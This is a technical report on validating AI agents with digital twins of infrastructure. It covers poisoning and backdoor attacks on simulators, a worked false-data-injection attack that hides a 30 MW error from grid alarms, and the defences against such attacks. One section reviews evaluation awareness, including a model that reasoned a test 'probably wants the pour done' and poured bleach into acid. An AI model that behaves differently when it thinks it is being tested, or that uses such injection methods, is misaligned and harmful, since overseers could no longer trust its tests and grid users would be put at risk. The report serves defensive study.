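Some twins are neural networks that engineers regularly retrain on new plant records, which gives an attacker another way to tamper with them. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) took a simulator trained on a million clean steps and altered up to 500 of the 5,000 records used to update it. In each altered record, they changed only the next state and kept the original state, action and reward.

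Across 12 simulated robot tasks, agents that planned with the poisoned simulator scored 4% to 25% lower in the original environment. The largest drop was in a running task, where the score fell from 637 to 478. Altering records in random directions lowered that score only to 607, but in two other tasks random alterations did more harm than the attacker's calculated ones. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the simulator's internal parameters, which an outsider usually would not.

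*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to infrastructure, using a simulation of SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for security research. The defence system keeps changing the plant's network addresses to confuse intruders, and a twin first checks that each change will not disturb the water process. When an attacker poisoned 10% of the twin's retraining records, the twin approved a change that took the process outside its safe range in 78.5% of trials. This figure is best read as approximate, because the paper counts 100 trials for each type of attack, which can't produce a half percent if each trial either succeeds or fails.

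### False readings in a live twin

An attacker who cannot reach the twin's files may still be able to falsify the readings that keep it up to date. Control centres expect some bad readings from faulty meters, so they run a *state estimator*, a program that finds the state of the grid that best fits all the readings together. In its simplified linear form, the program assumes

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, H describes how each reading depends on the state, and e is noise. The program chooses the estimate x̂ that makes the leftover differences, z − Hx̂, as small as possible overall. These differences are the *residual*, and a large residual sets off an alarm.

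Liu, Ning and Reiter, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can avoid the alarm. The attacker picks any false shift c in the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new readings are what the meters would have shown if the state really were x + c, so the estimate becomes x̂ + c. As *Targeted False Data Injection Attack against DC State Estimation without Line Parameters* (2021) sets out, the residual does not change:

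(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

For example, suppose two parallel lines join two substations whose voltage angles differ by x. The first line carries 10 MW per degree of difference and the second carries 20 MW. The true value of x is 5°, so the lines carry 50 and 100 MW, and slightly noisy meters read 51 and 99 MW.

| Readings | First line | Second line | Estimated angle | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
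| Honest | 51 MW | 99 MW | 4.98° | +1.2, −0.6 |
| First meter lowered by 10 MW | 41 MW | 99 MW | 4.78° | −6.8, +3.4 |
| Both lowered to match a shift of −1° | 41 MW | 79 MW | 3.98° | +1.2, −0.6 |

The crude attack on one meter makes the residual several times larger, while the coordinated attack hides 30 MW without changing the residual.

An agent trained in a twin calibrated on the coordinated readings would learn that the lines have spare capacity. Suppose the second line has a limit of 110 MW and carries 100 MW, but appears to carry about 80 MW in the twin. The agent would learn that it can add 25 MW and stay within the limit, but this would raise the real line's load to 125 MW. Validation would not reveal the error, because fresh readings from the same falsified meters would agree with the twin. A program that screened the agent's commands using those readings would calculate a load of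 about 105 MW and approve them.

The attacker must control every measurement within the affected area, according to *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (2020). The paper also argues that physical damage is hard to cause on a grid that follows the N−1 rule, under which operators leave enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one component. That spare capacity may absorb the error, but an agent that learns to run lines closer to their limits would use up some of it.

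In recent experiments, false readings have reached twins and agents, but none of the experiments trains an agent on a corrupted twin. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a nuclear testbed in which researchers set a plant simulator's cooling-water temperature to 200 °C, when the normal value was about 14.8 °C. A physical controller read the false value and passed it to the live twin. The twin's display marked the sensor in red, and an operator would surely have questioned a value that high.

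Subtler errors are more worrying. Tossa, Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Stepped Cyber-Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks*, recorded true and reported voltages separately on a simulated 14-node grid and found that false data made them differ significantly. An agent on such a grid would try to correct voltages that did not exist. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), false observations more than doubled the power use of a simulated system in which an agent controlled a battery. A stronger attack more than tripled it, but its changes to the readings were obvious.

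### Defences and their evidence

Rathbun and colleagues recommend that engineers guard against malicious developers by using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code they can review. They did not test whether reviewers would find the backdoor. Reviewers might well miss it, because domain randomisation also adds noise to observations and actions for legitimate reasons. They could usefully check whether the simulator ever carries out a different action from the one the agent chose and, if so, what determines when it does.

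Automatic checks on training data stop only the cruder attacks. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) found that older attacks produced rewards between −5 and +6 in a game whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1. A simple range check catches these with no false alarms. But the paper's own attack kept rewards within the real range and still succeeded every time in several environments. The untrusted-simulator attack does not alter rewards at all.

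Hu and colleagues tested a detector that flags records that disagree with a clean reference model. In one task, it caught 40% of aggressive poisoning and wrongly flagged 6% of clean data. It did hardly better than guessing against the stealthier version. In another task, discarding the most unusual records before training made the attack more harmful, possibly because this removed clean records instead of poisoned ones.

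Signatures protect files after someone has approved them. In Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues' design, a security chip checks the twin's neural network at start-up and should reveal any change to it, though they assume this works and do not measure it. Like hashes, signatures can't show that a file was safe when it was approved. A malicious developer can sign a poisoned simulator, and an operator can unknowingly sign a network retrained on false records. Neither a signature nor remote attestation proves that a reading is true.

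**Independent sensors.** Securing the right meters is the defense with the strongest theoretical support. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) uses a mathematical condition to determine which meters an operator must secure to rule out undetectable attacks on chosen parts of the grid. In the two-line example, securing one meter is enough because the attacker can then change only the other reading, and a 10 MW change produces the large residual in the table's middle row. An error small enough to pass for noise would still go undetected, and the guarantee fails if the attacker gains access to a meter that the operator believed was secure.

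**Physical consistency checks.** *Structural-constrained Methods for the Identification of Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) concludes that residuals alone cannot expose a coordinated attack and that detectors need further physical constraints. In the water plant, Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues added a check that a tank's inflow minus its outflow matches the change in the volume of water it holds. If the twin agrees with the sensors but the flows don't match the volume change, someone has probably falsified the readings and the twin has learned from them. A second rule flags cases where the twin suddenly disagrees with the sensors while the flows still match the volume change. The two rules together cut the success rate of poisoning from 78.5% to 12.1%.

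The check tolerates a mismatch of up to 0.35 cubic metres an hour. With the inlet valve open and the pump running, the tank should gain 0.7 cubic metres an hour. Falsified readings that showed a gain of 0.2 would fail the check, but readings that showed 0.4 would pass, and the unreported 0.3 would accumulate every hour. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues also state that the check cannot catch an attacker who knows the equation and falsifies both the readings and the command log.

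*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) examines attackers who know the physics. Its digital twin of a simulated oilfield compares readings from 15 instruments using relationships between pressure, flow and temperature. The twin detected every ordinary attack in the main test, half of them within 1.7 hours. Because early signs of an attack often resemble a faulty sensor, it correctly attributed the alarm to an attack only 42% of the time at first, and 73% of the time six hours later.

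Another attacker altered the readings of seven sensors while keeping them almost consistent with the twin's equations. The twin raised an alarm for 45% of these attacks, compared with about 8% expected by chance, but identified only 2% as attacks. The 45% may overstate how well the twin detects such tampering, because this attacker ignored how slowly temperatures change, which probably made the attacks easier to detect.

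The checks also depend on an accurate twin. When Aljumaily and colleagues moved theirs to a new simulated site without refitting it, it raised a false alarm about every two days and classified every problem as an attack. Refitting it to normal data from the new site solved this, but a twin refitted during an attack might treat the false readings as normal.

Other detectors have shown gains under easier conditions. *Digital Twin Degradation* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) looked for inconsistencies over time in three industrial datasets and reported reliable detection even when the twin was out of step with the plant or missing some of its data. On a laboratory testbed, *HySecTwin* (Holmes, Moshin and colleagues, 2026) combined fixed rules with a method that adds up several weak warning signs, and detected attacks up to 21.5% faster than with the rules alone. Neither result settles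 whether these detectors would notice an attacker who keeps all readings consistent.

**Retesting in a separately built simulator** can reveal poisoning that makes an agent worse at its ordinary job. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues could tell that their poisoned twin had approved unsafe changes because they also ran the plant in a second simulator, which was built from equipment data and shares no parameters with the twin. In the pump example, the high-speed policy would immediately score poorly in a second simulator with the true failure rate.

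Retesting does not reveal a backdoor. In the untrusted-simulator study, backdoored agents scored about as well as clean ones when the trigger was absent, as it would be in a retest. The real robots also worked normally until the foam appeared. Engineers who suspect a backdoor can instead replace the agent with one trained from scratch in the second simulator. This removes the backdoor only if the two simulators share no poisoned component. If engineers calibrated both on the same falsified readings, the new agent will also learn that the lines have spare capacity.

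## Whether a test in a twin can justify deployment

However carefully engineers retest an agent, at some point an operator has to decide whether good results in a simulator justify giving it control of the plant. The reasoning from "it passed in the twin" to "it is safe to deploy" depends on five premises:

1. The twin is valid for the conditions in which engineers tested the agent.
2. Those conditions cover the ones that the agent will meet in operation.
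3. The AI behaves in the plant as it did in the twin.
4. Nobody has tampered with the twin or the test results.
5. All of this stays true after deployment.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. An engineer who is 95% sure of each would be about 77% sure of all five if the doubts were independent, and possibly only 75% sure if they were not.

### What a clean record in the twin proves

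Suppose an agent runs a simulated plant for 10,000 independent days without a failure. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, show how to turn such a record into an upper limit on the failure rate. If the agent fails on a fraction q of days, the chance of 10,000 clean ones is (1 − q)^10,000. The 95% limit is the value of q at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

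(1 − q)^10,000 = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

At that rate, the agent would fail about once in nine years. But the limit applies only to failures in the twin, so engineers have to allow for the difference between the twin and the plant before extending it to the plant. *Total variation* is the largest difference between any event's probability in the twin and its probability in the plant. If it is at most 1% for a day's run, the agent's daily failure rate can be up to 1 percentage point higher in the plant than in the twin. Vincent and colleagues also add the difference to the limit, but they use a related measure, which for pass-or-fail results is the difference in failure rates.

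| Clean runs in the twin | Limit for the twin | Limit for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1.003% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1.0003% |

A limit of 1.03% allows nearly four failures a year, and a hundred times more computing hardly changes it.

Even the 1% is hard to justify. As in the simulation lemma, errors can accumulate over a run. A day contains 288 five-minute steps, so to guarantee a total variation of at most 1%, the twin could misplace at most about 0.0035% of the probability at each step. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the allowance may be difficult. Comparing failure rates directly doesn't help much either. If the agent never fails in the twin, showing that the two rates differ by less than one percentage point means showing that the plant's rate is below 1%. That would take 299 days on the plant without a failure, after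 which the engineers would no longer need the twin's result.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) takes a more detailed approach, estimating a limit on a model's error for each state and action at a stated confidence. The method relies on easily drawing many samples in parallel from a simulator. To get the same guarantee for a plant, an operator would need samples from the plant itself, including from states that operators try to avoid.

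Defenders of testing in twins can fairly reply that this calculation is too pessimistic, because it assumes every difference between twin and plant causes a failure. Engineers can instead run some of the same scenarios in both and measure how the differences affect the agent's results.

### Correcting the twin with paired trials

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of 10,000 scenarios in the twin. Engineers pick 100 of the scenarios at random and repeat them on the plant. In those 100, the agent succeeds 94 times in the twin and 88 times on the plant. The twin was 6 points too optimistic, so the corrected estimate is

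95% + (88% − 94%) = 89%

The margin of error depends on how often the individual results disagree. Suppose they disagree in eight scenarios: seven in which only the twin's run succeeded, and one in which only the plant's did. The variance of the differences is 8/100 − 0.06² = 0.0764, and the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(0.0764/100 + 0.95 × 0.05/10,000) = 5.4 points

The real trials alone would give 88% with a margin of 6.4 points, so adding the twin narrows the margin about as much as 37 extra real trials would. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs, and even a million twin runs would leave the margin at 5.4 points.

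The correction removes any error that is the same every time, so a twin with such an error is still useful. Unpredictable errors can do harm. With 12 disagreements instead of eight, for example, the margin would be 6.7 points, and the engineers would do better to ignore the twin.

Robotics researchers have measured the saving. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested two policies on a robot arm that picks up and places objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time plus hundreds of simulated ones. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to a self-driving car and a four-legged robot, but also scaled the simulator's contribution according to how well it predicts the real result.

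| System under test | Correlation between simulated and real results | Saving in real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, policy trained on one object | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| Arm, general policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| Arm, general policy, the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |
| Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 0.995 | 83% (138 paired samples matched 807 real ones) |
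| Four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 0.07 | Almost none |

The car's result is exceptional because the simulator reconstructed the same scenes the car had driven through, under the same driving policy. For a power grid, the nearest equivalent would be to let an agent control part of the network for a day and then replay that day in the twin.

For the four-legged robot, the researchers trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 pairs could replace 200 real tests. But training the network used another 50 pairs, so the net saving was about five tests.

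The savings for the arm also depend on the extra simulated objects coming from the same population as the real ones, but Badithela and colleagues had to take them from existing libraries of 3D models. A grid operator would make a similar mistake by correcting a year of simulated conditions with paired trials from a mild spring.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators without pairing the trials. To test whether the real success rate could be 80%, the method tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on success before each real trial. One permitted stake multiplies the money by 1.2 after a success and by 0.2 after a failure. If the true rate is 80%, the gambler breaks even on average (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1), and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Seventeen successes in a row would bring the total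 to about 22, which is enough to reject 80%. Repeating the test for every possible rate and keeping those that aren't rejected gives a 95% confidence range for the true rate.

The simulators are used only to set the stakes. Accurate simulators narrow the range by improving the bets, while bad ones widen it but don't make it invalid. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the ranges were on average 52% narrower than those from other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

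Engineers can also learn more from each trial by recording how well the agent did instead of only whether it passed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, describes a comparison that needed 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with graded scores. Graded scores suit a voltage agent's trials well, because voltages of 1.03 and 1.069 both pass a limit of 1.07, but 1.069 is much closer to failing.

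None of these methods helps much with rare failures. If twin and plant agreed in all 100 paired trials, the margin formula would give almost zero, but 100 agreements can't rule out a disagreement rate of up to 3%. Paired trials therefore provide good evidence about energy savings or average voltage errors, but little evidence that an agent will not cause a blackout. *Sim2Val* likewise states that its method estimates average performance and that validation must separately examine extreme results and known kinds of failure.

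### Training and testing in the same twin

Many projects test an agent in the same twin they used to train it. This risks optimisation bias, which affects safety limits as well as scores. Vincent and colleagues prove that if engineers calculate a 95% confidence limit for each of 20 policies and install the policy with the lowest limit, their confidence in that limit can fall to 36%. An engineer who retrains an agent until it passes makes a similar selection.

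The correction requires each of the 20 limits to hold with 99.74% confidence instead of 95%, which raises the limit for 10,000 clean runs from 0.03% to only 0.06%. With 1,000 candidates, it would be only 0.1%. Engineers can also avoid the problem by testing one final policy on scenarios that weren't used to train or select it.

This correction accounts for chance but not for errors in the twin. The agent may have learned to rely on those errors during training, and testing it on new scenarios in the same twin won't reveal them.

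Testing an agent in a second twin can expose errors in the twin it was trained in. But the training twin is often the best model the operator has, and a good agent might fail in a worse one because of the worse one's errors. Engineers can therefore investigate such a failure instead of automatically rejecting the agent. They lose some time if the cause is an error in the second twin, but they may find an error in the training twin that no number of further runs there would have revealed.

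### Conditions the test did not cover

A test with many runs may include few of the dangerous cases. Suppose two lines fail together on one day in a thousand. If engineers draw 10,000 simulated days at random, only about ten will include such a failure. If the AI makes no errors in any of the runs, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 0.03% for all days together, but 26% for the days when both lines fail.

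This is easy to fix in a twin, which is a real advantage over live testing. Engineers can simulate 10,000 double failures, calculate the limit for those days separately, and weight it by how often such days occur. They still need a good estimate of that frequency and a twin that is valid for those days. The method also works only for kinds of event that somebody has thought to include. If 0.5% of real days involve something missing from the test, those days alone could add 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate.

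The agent can also create new conditions by its own actions, as when it runs the grid at a voltage that human operators have always avoided. Limiting the agent to tested conditions is better than predicting that the tests cover whatever it will meet. Engineers can list the conditions they tested, such as ranges of load and voltage and the number of lines out of service, and return control to the old controller whenever the plant leaves them. They also need to test that the switch happens in time and that the old controller can cope with the state in which the agent leaves the plant.

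### Whether the AI behaves the same way in the plant

A small voltage policy with no memory or randomness gives the same output for the same input wherever it runs. Engineers can confirm this by feeding it readings recorded at the plant and comparing its outputs on the test computer and the plant computer. If the outputs match, any remaining difference between the policy's behavior in the twin and at the plant must come from the inputs or the timing, but the match doesn't rule out a backdoor.

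Language models are harder to test because they can respond to small signs that a situation is a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. From this activity, a simple classifier given one test prompt and one deployment prompt could tell which was which more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% by guessing.

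A model may detect the difference between a test and deployment without acting on it, and the evidence on whether it does act is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers changed how strongly models represented being in a test. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another experiment on open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), inserting or removing written remarks about being in a test had little or no effect on the answers.

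*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) reports the experiment closest to controlling equipment. It gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. One instruction was to mix two stock bottles, which turned out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. The same eleven tasks appeared in several forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm.

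Where the models' reasoning was visible, it mentioned a possible test in 19% of the hazardous episodes that called for a single answer and in 6% of those with continuous control. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test, it acted unsafely 24% of the time, compared with 39% otherwise. The type of episode may explain some of this difference, because single-answer episodes produced both more suspicion and fewer unsafe actions. Suspicion also did not always make the model more careful. In one episode, it reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured the bleach into the acid.

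The form of the test mattered more than suspicion did. Across the six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled the simulated arm, and the rate for DeepSeek's model rose from 2% to 80%. The three closed-weight models showed no measurable increase. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that answers safely in chat will also give safe commands to a plant. Alt did not repeat the tasks on a real arm.

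Counting how often models write that they are being tested probably understates how often they recognise a test, because a model may recognise one without writing so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests but treats the figure as a lower bound for this reason.

The rare faults that operators most want to simulate may be the easiest for a model to recognise as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that a model can reasonably infer it is in a test when it receives any high-stakes task that developers have not yet given models in real use. A control-room model that suddenly faces the loss of three lines on a calm afternoon could draw the same conclusion.

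Testers can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. When Alt's early tests presented the hazard at once, models often suspected a test, so he put one or two routine tasks first. The UK institute took tasks from its staff's real use of a coding model and ran them in the test environment, which helps separate clues in the task from clues in the software around it. Engineers could replay a week of ordinary control-room data in the twin, keeping the gaps and sensor noise, and introduce the fault partway through.

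If behaviour still differs between test and use, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends narrowing the safety claim to what the evidence supports. For a grid, the claim might become "the model gives sound advice on routine voltage problems when an engineer reviews it". The physical limits on the model's commands then matter more, because they work whether or not the model has recognised a test.

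### Whether the evidence is genuine

The statistics above are valid only if errors are accidental. An attacker who can edit the twin can hide a particular failure, and the 10,000 clean runs will then count in favour of the tampered version. The results can also belong to the wrong system. Lam and colleagues list mismatched software versions and impostor twins among the threats, so a test record should identify the exact versions of the twin, the policy and the settings.

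Paired trials give some protection because the plant does not share the twin's altered files. If the tampering hides a failure that occurs in 5% of scenarios, 100 random trials on the plant have a 99.4% chance of including at least one such scenario. If the failure occurs in 0.1% of scenarios, the chance drops to 9.5%. Chen and Weng's method gives stronger protection for estimates of average performance, since a tampered simulator can widen the estimated range but can't make it invalid. Both methods require plant measurements that haven't been tampered with, so the sensors that record the real trials should be separate from those that calibrated the twin.

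An operator can't prove that no tampering took place. A more reasonable standard is that an attacker would have to compromise several systems run by different people, and that the plant's own limits would contain the damage if an attacker succeeded.

### Whether the result stays true

Drift and changes to the agent can both make test results out of date. For example, the Zhangjiagang team retrained its agent twice a week, and each retraining produced a new policy that the old tests did not cover. A team can easily repeat 10,000 simulated runs that often, but usually not 100 trials on real equipment.

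*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reuses tests of earlier versions to reduce this burden. Its driving experiment used 200 results for a new policy and 1,000 for each of five earlier ones. The "real" results in this experiment came from a detailed simulator. A network trained on all of these results learned which road scenes tend to cause difficulty. Its predictions cut the variance of the new policy's estimated score by 38.4%, so the 200 tests gave as precise an estimate as about 325 would have alone. A second experiment tested a real robot arm that stacked blocks, using 100 real runs, 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy, and 200 photographs of starting positions from which the robot was never run. The variance again fell consistently.

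Infrastructure operators have an equivalent of the photographs, because they have years of records of conditions in which no agent acted. But the method is valid only if the records and the real tests represent the conditions in which the agent will work. For example, last year's records no longer represent a grid's conditions after a large solar farm connects to it.

Watching for failures is a slow way to notice that a test result is out of date. If the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1% of days, the first failure will take 100 days on average. Comparing the twin's predictions with the plant's measurements every five minutes gives 288 checks a day. If the error grows, operators can return the agent to an earlier stage of testing before anything fails. These checks can miss changes to protection settings, so operators should also review the agent's approval after every change to the plant's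 equipment or software.

### Gathering the missing evidence in stages

Passing a test in the twin seldom justifies giving an AI full control of a plant, but it can justify a limited trial to gather more evidence.

| Stage | How it works | What it adds | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The agent commands real controllers or relays, which engineers have wired to a simulated plant | Real delays, firmware and rejected commands | Everything that is still simulated |
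| Advisory operation | The agent reads live data and recommends actions, and people decide | Real readings, faulty sensors and unplanned events | The effects of advice that people reject |
| Limited authority | The agent controls a small part of the plant, or acts within a narrow range | The plant's response to the agent's own commands | Larger actions, and effects that appear only at full scale |

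Hardware-in-the-loop tests can measure details such as the circuit-breaker delays that Zhou and colleagues warn about. Engineers can connect one breaker's controller to the twin, measure the delay, and use that value for all the other simulated breakers. This is sound if the breakers are the same model and have the same settings, which engineers have to check.

**Advisory operation** produces evidence quickly, but a month of good advice is weaker evidence than a month of good control. An agent that makes one recommendation every five minutes makes 8,640 in 30 days. Operators see the outcomes of only the recommendations they follow. They tend to reject advice that looks risky, so the accepted advice will succeed more often than the agent would if it acted alone. The agent also benefits from the operators' work, because each decision starts from a state that they have kept safe.

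**Limited authority** fills part of that gap. In the earlier ride-through example, operators kept the voltage near 1.03, and solar plants disconnected at 1.06 although the twin assumed 1.10. If the agent could move the voltage by at most 0.01 from the operators' value, and fluctuations added another 0.01, the voltage would peak at 1.05 and no plant would disconnect. The trial would be safe even though the twin was wrong, but engineers would not discover the error because the voltage would never reach 1.06. Each extension of the agent's range is therefore a new experiment, and engineers should first check the settings that matter in the new range.

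Cautious trials take a long time to provide evidence about rare events. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur on fewer than 0.1% of days, an operator would need 2,995 days without a failure, or more than eight years. A hundred similar sites could provide that many in a month, but they might all share the same season, software and undiscovered fault. No realistic trial will show that the rarest failures can't happen, so the operator has to rely on limits that keep their consequences tolerable.

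### Finding faults and proving safety

Many defenders of twins make a more modest claim than the five premises require. They value a twin because it can find faults that no live test could, for instance by simulating every double line failure. Alt's experiment is another example, because no laboratory would use real chemicals to test whether an untested model refuses to pour bleach into acid. His simulated scenes exposed dangerous decisions even though they did not look like photographs.

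A twin needs less validity to find a fault than to prove safety because engineers can check a suspected fault afterwards. If an agent overloads a line in the twin, they can examine the case, confirm the line's data and repeat the calculation in another program. A false alarm wastes some hours. If the twin wrongly passes the agent, they have no suspected fault to check and may discover the mistake only when the real system fails.

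Suppose an agent has ten serious faults. A mediocre twin reveals six of them and also raises four false alarms. Engineers investigate all ten alarms and correct the six real faults, so the twin was clearly useful. The agent now passes every test in that twin, but it still has the four faults that the twin can't reveal. The more thoroughly engineers use a twin to find and fix faults, the less they can learn about the remaining faults from a clean final result in the same twin.

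A twin must still have some validity to be useful for finding faults. The original 1996 model of the western American grid, for example, would not have predicted the collapse. False alarms can also do harm, because retraining an agent to avoid an imaginary danger may push it towards a real one. A failure in the twin is therefore a good reason to delay deployment and investigate, while a pass mainly shows that the agent is ready for a harder test. Alt similarly warns that a good score on his own benchmark does not certify a model as safe to deploy on robots.

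## What standards and public guidance require of a simulation used as evidence

Existing standards and guidance each cover part of the question of how good a digital twin must be before an operator can rely on a test that an AI system passes in it. Some deal with twins, some with AI and some with simulation models in general, and only a few are binding.

### NIST on trusting a twin

The NIST report by Voas and colleagues is voluntary guidance for standards bodies and people who build twins. Besides its security analysis, it lists 14 considerations that affect whether a twin can be trusted. It defines trust as the probability that "the intended behavior and the actual behavior are equivalent" for a fixed context, environment and point in time.

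Under this definition, how far a twin can be trusted depends on how it is used. In the earlier ride-through example, the twin and the grid would have behaved alike nearly all the time while operators kept the voltage near 1.03. The same twin would be wrong whenever its accuracy mattered if it were used for an agent that lets the voltage reach 1.065, because that voltage trips the real solar plants but not the simulated ones.

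Several of the considerations are relevant to testing. A twin built after the plant may be less faithful than one built before it, because engineers can't discover everything inside existing equipment. Voas and colleagues give the example of commercial software whose source code the buyer never sees, and the control program in a solar inverter is often software like this. Physical parts also decay, even when idle, so the twin becomes less accurate unless someone updates it. A twin should also come with a record of the conditions and uses it was built for, since nobody can judge whether it is fit for purpose without one.

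For accuracy, they suggest borrowing a practice from critical software, in which independent teams write versions of the same program and a voting program compares the outputs. As with the ensembles described earlier, this helps only if the versions make different mistakes.

Certification could apply to the process of building a twin or to the finished twin. Certifying the process can cover later updates, but it gives only indirect evidence about any one twin. A certificate for the finished twin gives more direct evidence, but it may be out of date after the next change to the plant.

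Voas and colleagues do not set a level of trust that is enough for a given decision, and they concede that it is unclear which testing methods are most likely to show that a twin is correct. One option they mention is to declare the twin untestable and treat it as the "gold standard". That can make sense in a factory, where a product that differs from its design is defective, but not for a grid, because the twin is wrong whenever the two disagree.

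### Joint guidance on AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) approaches the problem from the AI side. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies, from seven countries in all.

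The agencies recommend that operators test AI in stages, starting on infrastructure built for testing, where a low-fidelity set-up is useful because it allows quick repetition. As the AI matures, operators can use more realistic non-production equipment, including hardware in the loop. The AI should move into production only after "sufficient testing in a non-production environment", and the purpose of that move is "additional testing".

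The advice on testing does not explain how much testing is enough or how to check that the test environment resembles the plant. According to the same advice, virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't need modelling, so this shortcut is not available for an agent whose job is to change voltages.

In the guidance, the agencies warn that an AI model may drift, becoming less accurate as it receives data unlike its training data, and that changes to the production process can affect its performance. They advise operators to monitor the AI, update it with new plant data, and continuously validate it in simulated environments before deployment. This validation works only if the simulation has also been updated.

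The agencies also tell operators to avoid exposing production data in non-production environments, which is hard to follow with a twin because it consists largely of production data. If a test needs the plant's real protection settings, the operator will have to protect the twin as strictly as the plant.

CISA and its partners also advise operators to limit AI's active control when no human is in the loop, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system. They acknowledge that current international AI standards are broadly designed for office and business computing, and that AI may not meet infrastructure safety standards.

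### Matching the evidence to the decision

Engineers in spaceflight and medicine have more detailed methods for judging a simulation. NASA issued its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. During that flight, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate damage from a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than the debris used to validate the program.

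The NASA standard rates a model from 0 to 4 on several factors, such as validation, the origin of its input data and the robustness of its results. On the original validation scale, a model scores 0 if the evidence is insufficient, 2 if its results agree with experiments on simplified problems, and 4 if they agree with data from the real system. The ride-through twin could score 4 for ordinary voltages and 0 for voltages above 1.04, so a single score would be misleading.

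ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for medical devices, makes the required evidence depend on the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration built on it in guidance of 2023, which is not binding. An assessor works through these steps:

1. State the question that the decision-maker has to answer.
2. Define the *context of use*, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and under what conditions.
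3. Assess the *model risk*. This combines the model's influence on the decision, compared with other evidence, and the harm that a wrong decision could do.
4. Set a goal for each of 13 credibility factors in proportion to that risk. They include errors in the software, the quality of the comparison data, and the relevance of the validation tests to the context of use.
5. Gather the evidence and decide whether it meets the goals.

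Neither standard was written for power grids, but a grid operator could borrow the method. Applied to the ride-through example, it might give the following results:

| Decision | Twin's influence | Harm if the twin is wrong | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the agent's advice to operators | Low, because people decide | Low, if they check the advice | Agreement with routine measurements |
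| Let the agent move the voltage by up to 0.01 from the operators' value | Medium, because a fixed limit also protects the grid | Moderate | Validation across the permitted range, on data not used for calibration |
| Let the agent use any voltage up to 1.07 | High, because nobody has run the grid there | Several plants may disconnect at once | Trip settings read from every plant, recordings of disturbances at similar voltages, and a check in a separately built twin |

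The method helps here mainly by making the assessor compare the validation data with the intended use. The records stop at about 1.04 and the agent would go to 1.065, so the last decision fails on relevance no matter how closely the twin matches the records. The operator can then collect better evidence or make a more modest decision.

The grades depend on judgement, though, and an operator in a hurry can choose convenient ones. Calling an agent "advisory" lowers the twin's graded influence, but its real influence is high if control-room staff accept nearly all of the advice without checking it.

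These frameworks also focus on honest mistakes. A record of where the data came from may expose some tampering, but a good validation score does not rule out falsified readings.

### Virtual testing of automated vehicles

Road vehicles have the most developed legal rules for simulated evidence. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems in the countries that apply it. It lets manufacturers use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or a public road. The manufacturer must show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario concerned, and how well its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation may not replace the physical tests the regulation prescribes.

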